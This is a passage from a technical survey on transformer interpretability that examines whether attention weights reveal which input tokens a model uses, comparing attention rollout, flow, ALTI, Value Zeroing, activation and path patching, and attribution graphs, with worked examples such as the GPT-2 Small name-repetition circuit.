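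*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives a more direct idea of what a reader loses by ignoring some of the routes. Its method passes credit backwards from the model's prediction, through heads and MLPs, to the input tokens. At each head it can follow either the keys alone or the keys, queries and values together. On 100 Alice-and-Bob prompts, all three versions of the method that followed every route gave "Alice" more credit than the first "Bob" in 99 percent of cases. With the keys alone, this happened in 55 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the version. The method also recovered the known connections in GPT-2 Small by type: inhibition heads feed the movers' queries, duplicate-token and induction heads feed the inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys. For each connection, the expected heads ranked among the strongest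 contributors in at least 95 percent of runs.

However, they had to know which type of composition to look for. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads received large scores because so many paths run through them. The method also assigns equal credit to queries, keys and values by assumption, so it can't show which matters most. Researchers also already knew that the task involved all three.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much layers depend on one another in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten school mathematics problems and recorded how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the computation at later token positions, apart from a few layers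 at the very top. When they removed a layer's output only from the direct input of each later layer, the effects on later positions were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, some far apart. Csordás and colleagues take these pairs to be mechanisms such as induction heads.

These measurements cover whole layers, including MLPs, so they can't separate Q-, K- and V-composition. They suggest that long chains of heads in the upper layers are uncommon, at least on this kind of text. But the heads there still read what the first half of the model has written, so their heatmaps can't safely be interpreted as links between tokens.

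## Can attention weights be chained back to the input tokens?

If an attention weight points to a position rather than a token, one could try to use the weights in earlier layers to work out what that position contains. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow, which need only the attention patterns from a single run of the model. Both worked well on the small model in their paper but do badly on current text generators, partly because the patterns leave out what each head reads and writes, and partly because of how the methods add up the routes between positions.

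### Attention rollout

Rollout first averages the patterns of all heads in a layer into one pattern $A$. It then mixes in the identity matrix to stand for the residual connection:

$$\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5\,\mathrm{I}.$$

Each position thus keeps half of its own state and takes the other half from wherever it attends. Finally, rollout multiplies these matrices through the layers,

$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1,$$

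and treats $R_{ij}$ as the share of token $j$ in the hidden state at position $i$. For each route from the token to the position, the multiplication takes the product of the weights along the way, and then it adds up the routes.

The three-position example used above for virtual attention heads shows how much the residual term matters. The first layer had the pattern on the left below, and adding the residual gives the matrix on the right:

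$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.35 & 0.65 & 0\\ 0 & 0.35 & 0.65\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, position 3's weights change from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Multiplying this new row by $\hat A_1$ gives (0.19, 0.45, 0.36). The product of the raw patterns was (0.66, 0.31, 0.03), so adding the residual moves the largest share from the first token to the second.

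In the last layer of Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number model, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out tokens, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. In the first layer, rollout did worse than the raw weights, at 0.32 compared with 0.69. Rollout differs from the raw weights in that layer only by the added identity matrix, which raises the weight that the classifying position puts on itself. The lower correlation is therefore presumably due to one misplaced entry in a short ranking.

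The improvement was also much smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, when it was used to classify film reviews. Rollout's correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights.

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the most that could flow from it to the final position within those capacities. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the first token can send 0.05 along the route that stays at position 1 until the second layer and 0.35 along the route through position 2, for a total of 0.40. The other two tokens score 0.75 and 0.55.

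These scores add up to 1.70, although the pipes into the final position can carry only 1, because the method calculates each token's flow as if the others were absent. An earlier proof held that the flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) argue that this proof is flawed because the tokens compete for capacity. They restore the result by defining the joint payoff as the sum of the separate flows, which they acknowledge makes the result trivial.

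### Rollout and the exact path sum

For a model with two layers and one head in each, multiplying out rollout's two matrices gives

$$\tfrac14\left(\mathrm{I} + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1\right).$$

These are the four routes from the path expansion above, without the OV products $W_1$ and $W_2$. Rollout would be correct, up to the factor of a quarter, if every head copied the whole vector unchanged. This assumes fixed attention patterns and ignores MLPs and normalisation.

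Heads don't do that. In the example, the second token's exact contribution to the final state at position 3 is

$$(0.7\,W_1 + 0.8\,W_2 + 0.31\,W_2W_1)\,x_2 .$$

Suppose the first head copies the token unchanged and the second head copies it multiplied by −0.63. The second token's contribution to position 3 is then $(0.7 - 0.504 - 0.195)x_2 = 0.001x_2$, which is almost zero. Rollout still assigns that token 45 percent, the largest share of the three.

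When a layer has several heads, rollout also averages their attention patterns, whereas path expansion pairs each pattern with its own OV circuit. Rollout therefore counts a head that writes almost nothing to the residual stream as much as one that writes a lot.

### Vector lengths and the true size of the residual

The first thing later researchers put back was the length of what a head moves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the weight $A_{ij}$ with

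$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = W_O\,(W_V x + b_V),$$

where $b_V$ is a constant that the head adds to its values. Apart from that constant, $f$ is the head's OV circuit.

They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads often put very large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors $f(x)$ at the separator are short. The rank correlation between weight and length there was −0.69, so the two largely cancel and the separator adds little to the heads' output. Across the vocabulary, rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights showed no such pattern (0.06). A heatmap of the weights therefore exaggerates the separator's contribution and doesn't show that common words contribute less.

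In a follow-up, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and normalisation. Normalisation divides the whole sum by one number, so with that number taken from the actual run, they could split the normalised vector exactly into one part per position. They then calculated a mixing ratio,

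$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i\rVert}.$$

The table gives the average ratio per layer for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

| What the ratio counts | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights with rollout's residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
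| Vector lengths, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths with the residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths with the residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's half-and-half assumption therefore overstates the context added at every layer by a factor of about two and a half, and the error compounds. If a BERT position kept 81.2 percent of its state at each of twelve layers, about 8 percent of its token would remain through the residual alone. If it kept rollout's 50 percent, 0.03 percent would remain. Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure put the own token's median share after the last layer at 10.7 percent, far closer to the 8 percent estimate. The agreement may be partly luck, since lengths don't simply multiply and the ratio ignores the MLPs.

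A low ratio does not by itself answer the mixing objection because, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out, the vector that the residual connection carries forward is already a mixed hidden state. A layer that preserves 81 percent of a position's state can therefore preserve less than 81 percent of the information from its input token.

### ALTI and Value Zeroing

Length alone can't distinguish a vector that supports the result from one that works against it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tried to fix this with a method called ALTI. They kept the split into one part per position and measured how close each part lies to the total. If $T_{ij}$ is the part of the output $y_i$ that comes from position $j$, its score is

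$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\right)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. In one dimension, suppose the parts are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. By length, the second part would get a quarter of the credit. ALTI gives it none, which is an improvement, although zero makes it look irrelevant when it actually opposed the result. ALTI then multiplies the layers' score matrices together, as rollout does with attention weights.

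To test ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of the tokens, highest scores first, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on film reviews, the drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with the best gradient method, 0.174 with GlobEnc (which multiplies vector lengths through the layers), and 0.074 with rollout. In a comparison with Euclidean distance throughout, using plain vector lengths in ALTI's procedure reduced the drop from 0.300 to 0.134. Most of the gain over the length-based method therefore seems to come from taking direction into account.

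ALTI leaves out the MLPs. Value Zeroing, the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, includes them by running the layer again. To score position $j$'s effect on position $i$, it sets the value vectors at $j$ to zero in every head, leaves queries and keys alone so that the attention pattern stays the same, and compares the layer's output with the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\right).$$

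Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output of the layer at $i$, and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output with the values at $j$ removed.

The paper tested this on BERT with sentences in which one word determines a grammatical form, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". It multiplied the Value Zeroing scores through the layers and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each token. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19, and rollout on the raw weights −0.10 and −0.07. Value Zeroing had the highest correlations, but even 0.31 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

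All of these methods score each layer separately and then multiply the scores across layers. Because the scores are non-negative, contributions from two routes cannot cancel. In the example with the factor of −0.63, any of these methods would still give credit to a token whose contributions cancel between layers.

### Tests on text-generating models

Most of this work used BERT-like models, which have no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that with a mask, both rollout and flow would favour the first tokens of a text. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) found that this effect was strong. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout's correlation with closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across the paper's datasets, so rollout also tended to give higher scores to tokens further from the answer.

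This happens because a route in a masked model can only stay in place or move forward, and an early token has more places to stop on the way. Across $L$ layers, the number of routes from position $s$ to position $t$ is

$$\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it and about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Jin and colleagues prove that if every connection had the same strength, a token's rollout score would grow with the number of routes and its flow score would grow in proportion to the distance. Even though real weights aren't equal, a huge number of weak routes can still outweigh a few strong ones. Metzger and colleagues had proposed a correction for flow that gives every token the same score when all weights are equal, but the main comparison in *RIFT* used flow without it.

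Jin and colleagues' own method scores only the best single route from a token to the answer. It uses the same averaged weights and half-and-half residual as rollout, assigns each step a length of one divided by its weight, and finds the shortest route. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing tokens in lookup tasks and in questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and found a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68. The effects of two different random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, which left little room for improvement.

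The method still ignores OV circuits, so in these tasks adding up weak routes seems to have done more damage than leaving them out. But these tasks mostly require the model to find and copy one item. A single route might do much worse when the answer depends on combining many parts of a text.

Other recent tests of rollout gave similar results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that different language models produce similar rollout scores (a median $r^2$ of 0.861), but these scores explained at most 2 percent of the variation in the effects of removing parts of the input. We would expect this if rollout mostly reflects position, which is the same for every model. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six models and found that it was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and varied little between sentences.

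*Noiser* (2025) compared attribution methods on six text generators with up to 9 billion parameters. On its faithfulness score, rollout averaged −0.03, about the same as last-layer attention at −0.04, while multiplying each input by its gradient scored 0.59. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a version of rollout that includes the value vectors as part of its method. Replacing that version with plain rollout worsened all three of the paper's measures of agreement with interventions.

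Less is known about how ALTI and Value Zeroing perform on current models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) included Value Zeroing among their baselines for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and noted that it needs many runs of the model. They also found that a common type of test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, favors methods that give high scores to everything, because more of the text is kept. When they held the expected number of kept words constant, no method was consistently best at finding words that suffice for the prediction.

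### What an attention weight can prove

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, approached the problem from the other side, by proving what can and can't follow from attention weights. They checked all thirteen of their results in the proof language Lean. Their first result concerns a single head. If the normalised state at an earlier position $s$ changes by a small vector $\delta$, the head's output at $t$ changes by approximately

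$$A_{ts}\left[\,W_O W_V\,\delta \;+\; \frac{q_t\cdot (W_K\,\delta)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; W_O\,(v_s - \bar v_t)\right],$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of the values. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the value at $s$. The second is the effect of changing its key, which shifts attention towards or away from $s$. The weight $A_{ts}$ multiplies both, so a small change at $s$ can't affect the head's output unless the head attends to $s$.

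Normalisation and MLPs work on each position separately, so the result extends through the layers. A small change in a span of tokens can affect a later position only through a chain of nonzero attention weights, and Xu and colleagues give an upper bound on the effect that shrinks with those weights. This supports rollout's basic idea that influence travels along chains of attention. But softmax gives every unmasked token a nonzero weight, so in an ordinary text generator a chain connects every earlier token to every later position. Weights are exactly zero only where a mask applies, as in layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens.

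The other results show why attention weights are not enough. A head can put almost all its weight on a span with no net effect on the residual stream, because its OV circuit may be zero or another head with the same pattern may write the exact opposite.

In a stronger version of this argument, one head puts 0.6 of its weight on span X and 0.4 on span Y. A second head attends entirely to X and writes −0.6 times what the first head would write if it attended only to X. The contributions from X cancel, so only Y affects the output, although both heads attend more to X than to Y. Any score that never falls as attention rises must therefore rank X at least as high as Y. For this one layer, rollout would give X four times as much credit as Y.

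A tiny weight doesn't prove that a span is irrelevant either. Suppose a head splits its attention between a span and the start of the text, and the span contains a switch that can be −1 or 1. The head's score for the span is 20 times the switch, and its score for the start of the text is 0. When the switch is −1, the weight on the span is about $2\times10^{-9}$. When the switch is 1, nearly all the weight moves to the span, and the output can change completely. The bound above doesn't rule this out because it covers only small changes.

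Value Zeroing would miss such an effect because it keeps the recorded attention pattern. Huang and Chan propose testing attribution methods both with frozen patterns and with patterns that the model recomputes after each change.

This second problem may be rare in practice. Xu and colleagues collected prompts from open-source programs that insert pieces of text, such as a user's question or a document, into a template. Three language models judged whether the output reflected each inserted span. For Qwen3-8B, they judged that the output reflected 11,746 spans. Each of these spans received a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads, and the median span received one from over 1,000.

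A more practical concern was that a model can attend to a span without using it. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from every head's attention weights whether the output reflects a span. When they let it count attention only as evidence that a span was used, its accuracy score on development data fell from 96.5 to about 92, where 50 is chance. Averaging the heads of each layer, as rollout does, also lowered their main accuracy measure by 6.6 to 13.7 points, depending on the model. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, did not improve results on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the classifier had already learned which heads were reliable.

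Xu and colleagues also prove that gradients and removal tests can both miss a span the model used. If the model gives its output a probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability is at most proportional to $1-p$, so it almost vanishes when the model is confident, even if the span decided the answer. Removing a span has no effect if the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt. When they added two more copies of a span's content, the score for detecting its use by removal fell from 92.9–96.6 to 54.0–68.8, while their classifier stayed at 99.0 or higher. Low agreement between an attention map and gradients or blanking-out is therefore not always due to errors in the map, although that can hardly explain why flow ranks tokens by position.

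### The direct route

Xu and colleagues also report how much of a span's influence takes the direct route, in which a position that predicts part of the output attends to the span itself, so the information moves between positions only once. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71 percent of the effect of removing a span. Adding routes with one intermediate position did not make the classifier more accurate.

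This supports reading attention maps at the level of whole spans. If most information first collected at commas or line breaks before moving on, the direct route would carry much less. In *RIFT*, too, for 94 to 100 percent of prompts, the best route from the token holding the answer moved between positions only once. That result is weaker evidence because the scoring favours such routes. It adds a penalty of between 1 and 2 per layer for staying in place, but at least 2 and usually far more for every move.

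The 71 percent figure doesn't show that hidden states are unmixed. A span can be an entire document, so its tokens can mix with each other without counting against the direct route. An output position may also attend to the span in a late layer, after the states there have taken in information from earlier parts of the prompt. The attention head could then be reading the span's content as the model has interpreted it in context, or something that an earlier head wrote there.

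The 71 percent figure is also a median for one model. In half of the cases the direct route carried less than that, and the rest of the effect had to arrive by other routes, including through intermediate positions. Longer routes made little difference to the classifier, but this is only weak evidence against them, because the classifier predicted whether the output used a span at all, not which of the span's tokens mattered or how.

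### State-space layers

The theorem about attention routes assumes that only attention moves information between positions. Some newer models replace many attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running memory along the text and let it decay at a rate that depends on the input. A position in such a layer can influence later ones by writing content into the memory, which later outputs include with a weight we can calculate, much like an attention weight. It can also influence them by making the memory decay, which weakens everything written before it.

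Xu and colleagues prove that the effect of this decay doesn't depend on how strongly later positions read the position that caused it. If a token halves the memory, it halves what earlier tokens contribute to every later output, even if no later position reads the token itself. In attention, a token can also reduce the attention weights of other tokens, but the equation above shows that, for small changes, this effect is proportional to the token's own attention weight.

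One of the test models, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, has 21 state-space layers and only 4 attention layers among its 42. The classifier scored 81.1 on it, compared with 84.1 to 86.7 on the three ordinary transformers. Each of the three transformers also processed Nemotron's prompts and outputs. Classifiers using their attention weights scored 83.2 to 84.3 at predicting which spans Nemotron had used, slightly better than the classifier using Nemotron's own weights.

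## How do circuit analyses follow information between positions?

Attention weights alone aren't enough to establish which token a later position used, so researchers usually change something inside the model and see how the output changes. They swap a vector for one from another run, or block attention from one position to another. They use these interventions to work backwards from the output and assemble a circuit, which is the set of components that account for most of the model's performance on a task, together with the connections between them.

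### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A comparison prompt could replace the first "John" with "Tom", so that no name occurs twice.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the state saved from the comparison prompt.
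3. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and measure the change in the output. A common measure is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

Researchers can also patch something smaller than a hidden state, such as the output of one head. Many reverse the test, putting a state from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt to see whether it restores the right answer.

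Any difference between the two saved states must come from the words that differ between the prompts. In the example, the second "John" is the same token in both, so patching its embedding would change nothing. If patching the state there at a later layer changes the output, that state must contain information from the first name. This traces the information to its source without assuming that a position stands for its own token.

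The test doesn't show how the information got there or where it went next. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. Patching also can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. Both prompts in the example have a name in the same place, so the patch can't show whether the model relies on that.

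### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. The method depends on the stream being a sum. Suppose an early head writes $a$ on the main prompt and $a'$ on the comparison prompt, and a later head computes its query from the stream $x$. Leaving aside MLPs and normalisation, path patching changes that query to

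$$q' = W_Q\,(x - a + a').$$

Only one term of the sum changes, and only for this query. Every other part of the model still receives $a$. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the main prompt again with all heads held at their saved outputs, except the sending head, which gets its output from the comparison prompt. MLPs and normalisation respond to the change.
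3. Record the query that the receiving head would compute in this run.
4. Run the main prompt once more, changing nothing but that query, and measure the output.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means only that the connection doesn't pass through another head. The receiver can also be a head's keys, its values or the final state, so the method can distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition by experiment.

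A large effect shows that the model uses what the sender wrote through this connection. To find where that information came from, researchers treat the sender as the new receiver and look for earlier heads that affect it.

### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a simpler intervention. To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. They did this in every head of several neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

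A large fall shows that something important normally passes directly from $j$ to $i$ in those layers. Like the blocking test by Dong and colleagues, it doesn't show what passed or which token it came from. A small fall is harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues point out that the information may already have passed from $j$ to $i$ in an earlier layer, which is why they block a range of layers instead of one. It may also have travelled through a third position. Softmax complicates interpretation further by redistributing the blocked weight, so position $i$ receives more than usual from the remaining positions.

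### The repeated name in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues used these methods on the Mary-and-John task, which is the same as the Alice-and-Bob task above. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3 percent of prompts, and the average difference was 3.56. Their comparison prompts used three unrelated names so that no name was repeated.

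The analysis worked backwards from the output, but the information is easier to follow forwards. It moves from the first "John" to the next word, "went", then to the second "John", and then to the final "to".

Information travels from the first "John" to the second by two routes. In the first, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" directly to the first. In the second, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy "John" to the position of "went", and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 at the second "John" then attend to "went" because its key matches their query. Both routes record at the second "John" that the name has occurred before.

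At the final "to", the four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Path patching showed that the earlier heads affect the inhibition heads mainly through their values, so the inhibition heads copy what the earlier heads wrote at the second "John" to the last position.

At the final position, the copied record changes the queries of mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads' queries, the mover heads shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

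A word-labelled heatmap of an inhibition head would link "to" with "John", but it wouldn't show whether the head moves the name itself or other information. To find out, Wang and colleagues built prompts that varied the repeated name separately from where it first occurred. They then patched the inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into normal runs.

| Source of the inhibition heads' output | Logit difference |
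|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.55 |
| Random names, same positions | 2.45 |
| Same repeated name, first two names swapped | −0.99 |
| Random names, first two names swapped | −1.96 |

Changing the names weakened the model's preference for "Mary", but changing the position of the first mention reversed it. Across all six combinations that they tried, the results came close to

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

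$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads' output gives the original position of the first mention and −1 if it gives the position of the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the output gives the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The position has more than twice as much effect as the name.

Wang and colleagues found a greater contrast one step further back, when they patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". Altering the position signal had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8 percent. So these heads mostly write a pointer to the first "John". The pointer seems to be relative, because lengthening the opening without changing the distance between the two mentions made almost no difference, but Wang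 and colleagues could not say exactly how the model encodes it.

This is a clear case of the mixing objection. The inhibition heads attend to "John", but the most important information they take from that position is about another position. A reader could find the link between the two mentions in the heatmap of head 3.0, but path patching shows that head 7.9 reads what head 3.0 wrote, which can't be seen in either head's heatmap.

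The complete circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages from the comparison prompts, the model kept 87 percent of its logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect.

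The circuit is still incomplete. Knocking out all three mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. A component can therefore matter in a normal run even if removing it has little effect. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then perform equally badly if the circuit is complete. For some sets of heads, found by a deliberate search, the logit differences of the two were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

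The task itself doesn't require a relay through the second mention of the repeated name either. Adhikari's one-layer model solves a symbolic version of the task with two heads. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names, and the other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one, so adding their outputs cancels the wrong name. Both heads work on bare embeddings, so the mixing objection doesn't arise. But in his two-layer model, the second mention again appears to collect information for the next layer.

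### Low-rank channels between the heads

*Talking Heads* examines how much of the stream these heads use to communicate. The composition score for whole matrices was of little help, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper therefore splits each head's output-value matrix with the singular value decomposition:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

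Each term reads a single direction $v_k$ and writes a single direction $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. Scoring the terms separately made the connections between heads much clearer. One term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to the queries of mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant terms. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads' values mainly through two terms. These heads apparently communicate through one- or two-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream.

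To test this, the researchers deleted one term at a time and measured how much more the mover attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring term of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although head 7.3 was an exception. The effects are modest, but each deletion left the other inhibition heads intact.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction. Large multiples made the mover avoid either the first name or the second, depending on the multiple's sign, whichever names they were. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the prompt, and the head's attention pattern had no influence. The channel therefore appears to specify which name to avoid by its order, which fits the position signal that Wang and colleagues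 found.

Such narrow channels may also limit what the model can do. In another task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. When the researchers set the channels of the inhibition heads by hand according to the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent. At around nine or ten objects, the regions of the channel space that select each object became small and fragmented, and the method helped less.

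The same analysis found no comparable channel for K-composition between previous-token and induction heads, so it is unclear how general the pattern is. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of the same name circuit in finer detail and finds more redundant paths, as well as the features that carry information between heads.

### Factual recall

Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The correct completion is "Apple".

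Information about the subject builds up at its last token, here "Music". The researchers translated the hidden state there into vocabulary words, and by the later layers close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLPs' contributions at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88 percent, while cancelling the attention heads' contributions reduced it by less than 30 percent.

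In the knockout experiments, stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Stopping it from attending to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation apparently reaches the last position first, and heads there then use it to extract the right fact about the subject. In 68.2 percent of prompts, the attention output of at least one layer already had the final answer as its top word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

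A heatmap would correctly link the prediction to the subject through "Music", but that position holds more than a mixture of input tokens. The prompt doesn't include the fact that Apple owns the company, so the model must supply it from its weights. In these two models, most of that contribution seems to come from the MLPs. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

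### Position-aware circuits

Working out a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that automatic methods usually give each connection a single score, summed over all positions in the prompt. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can then score near zero, and one that matters a great deal at a single position can score lower than one that matters slightly everywhere.

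Both problems affected which connections ranked highest on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of connections. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5 percent. Using a different sample of prompts changed only about 4 percent.

Their own method treats each position separately. A head at position $i$ has three connections to every position it can read, one each for the query, the key and the value. To score the value connection from the second "John" to the final "to", for example, the method replaces only that value vector with the one from a comparison prompt. It recomputes the head's output, which changes from $z$ to $z^*$, and estimates the effect on the output measure $M$ as

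$$(z^* - z)^{\top}\,\nabla_z M .$$

The method recomputes the head's own softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for the effect on the rest of the model. This should help with the problem Elhage and colleagues raised, where a gradient nearly vanishes because a head already attends with near certainty. The problem can still arise in later heads.

Prompts of different lengths are another difficulty, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can define and label the spans. On GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits reproduced the models' answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and a score for a whole span doesn't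 show which of its tokens mattered.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace information on a single prompt without a comparison prompt. They train a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using features, most of which are inactive on any given token. For the prompt under study, they add the remaining error as a fixed correction and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation. One feature then affects the input to another linearly, even when the two are at different positions.

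If feature $s$ at position $j$ affects feature $t$ at position $i$ through one head, the strength of that link is

$$a_s\, A_{ij}\; r_t^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, w_s ,$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, $w_s$ is the direction it writes and $r_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The full link adds up all routes through heads and residual connections. A graph of these links leads from the output back to the input tokens.

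The graph has a separate link for each feature at a position, instead of one weight for the whole position, and each feature has links to its own sources. This responds directly to the mixing objection, at least for the information that attention heads move. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the three main paths begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features for producing the first letter of each word.

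Tracing can stop where the features miss something, because each correction enters the graph as an error node, which has no incoming links. In one prompt, a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal. The second network may also reach the same results by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model. They found that predictions of the effects were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open software library for such graphs, has been tested by its developers on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

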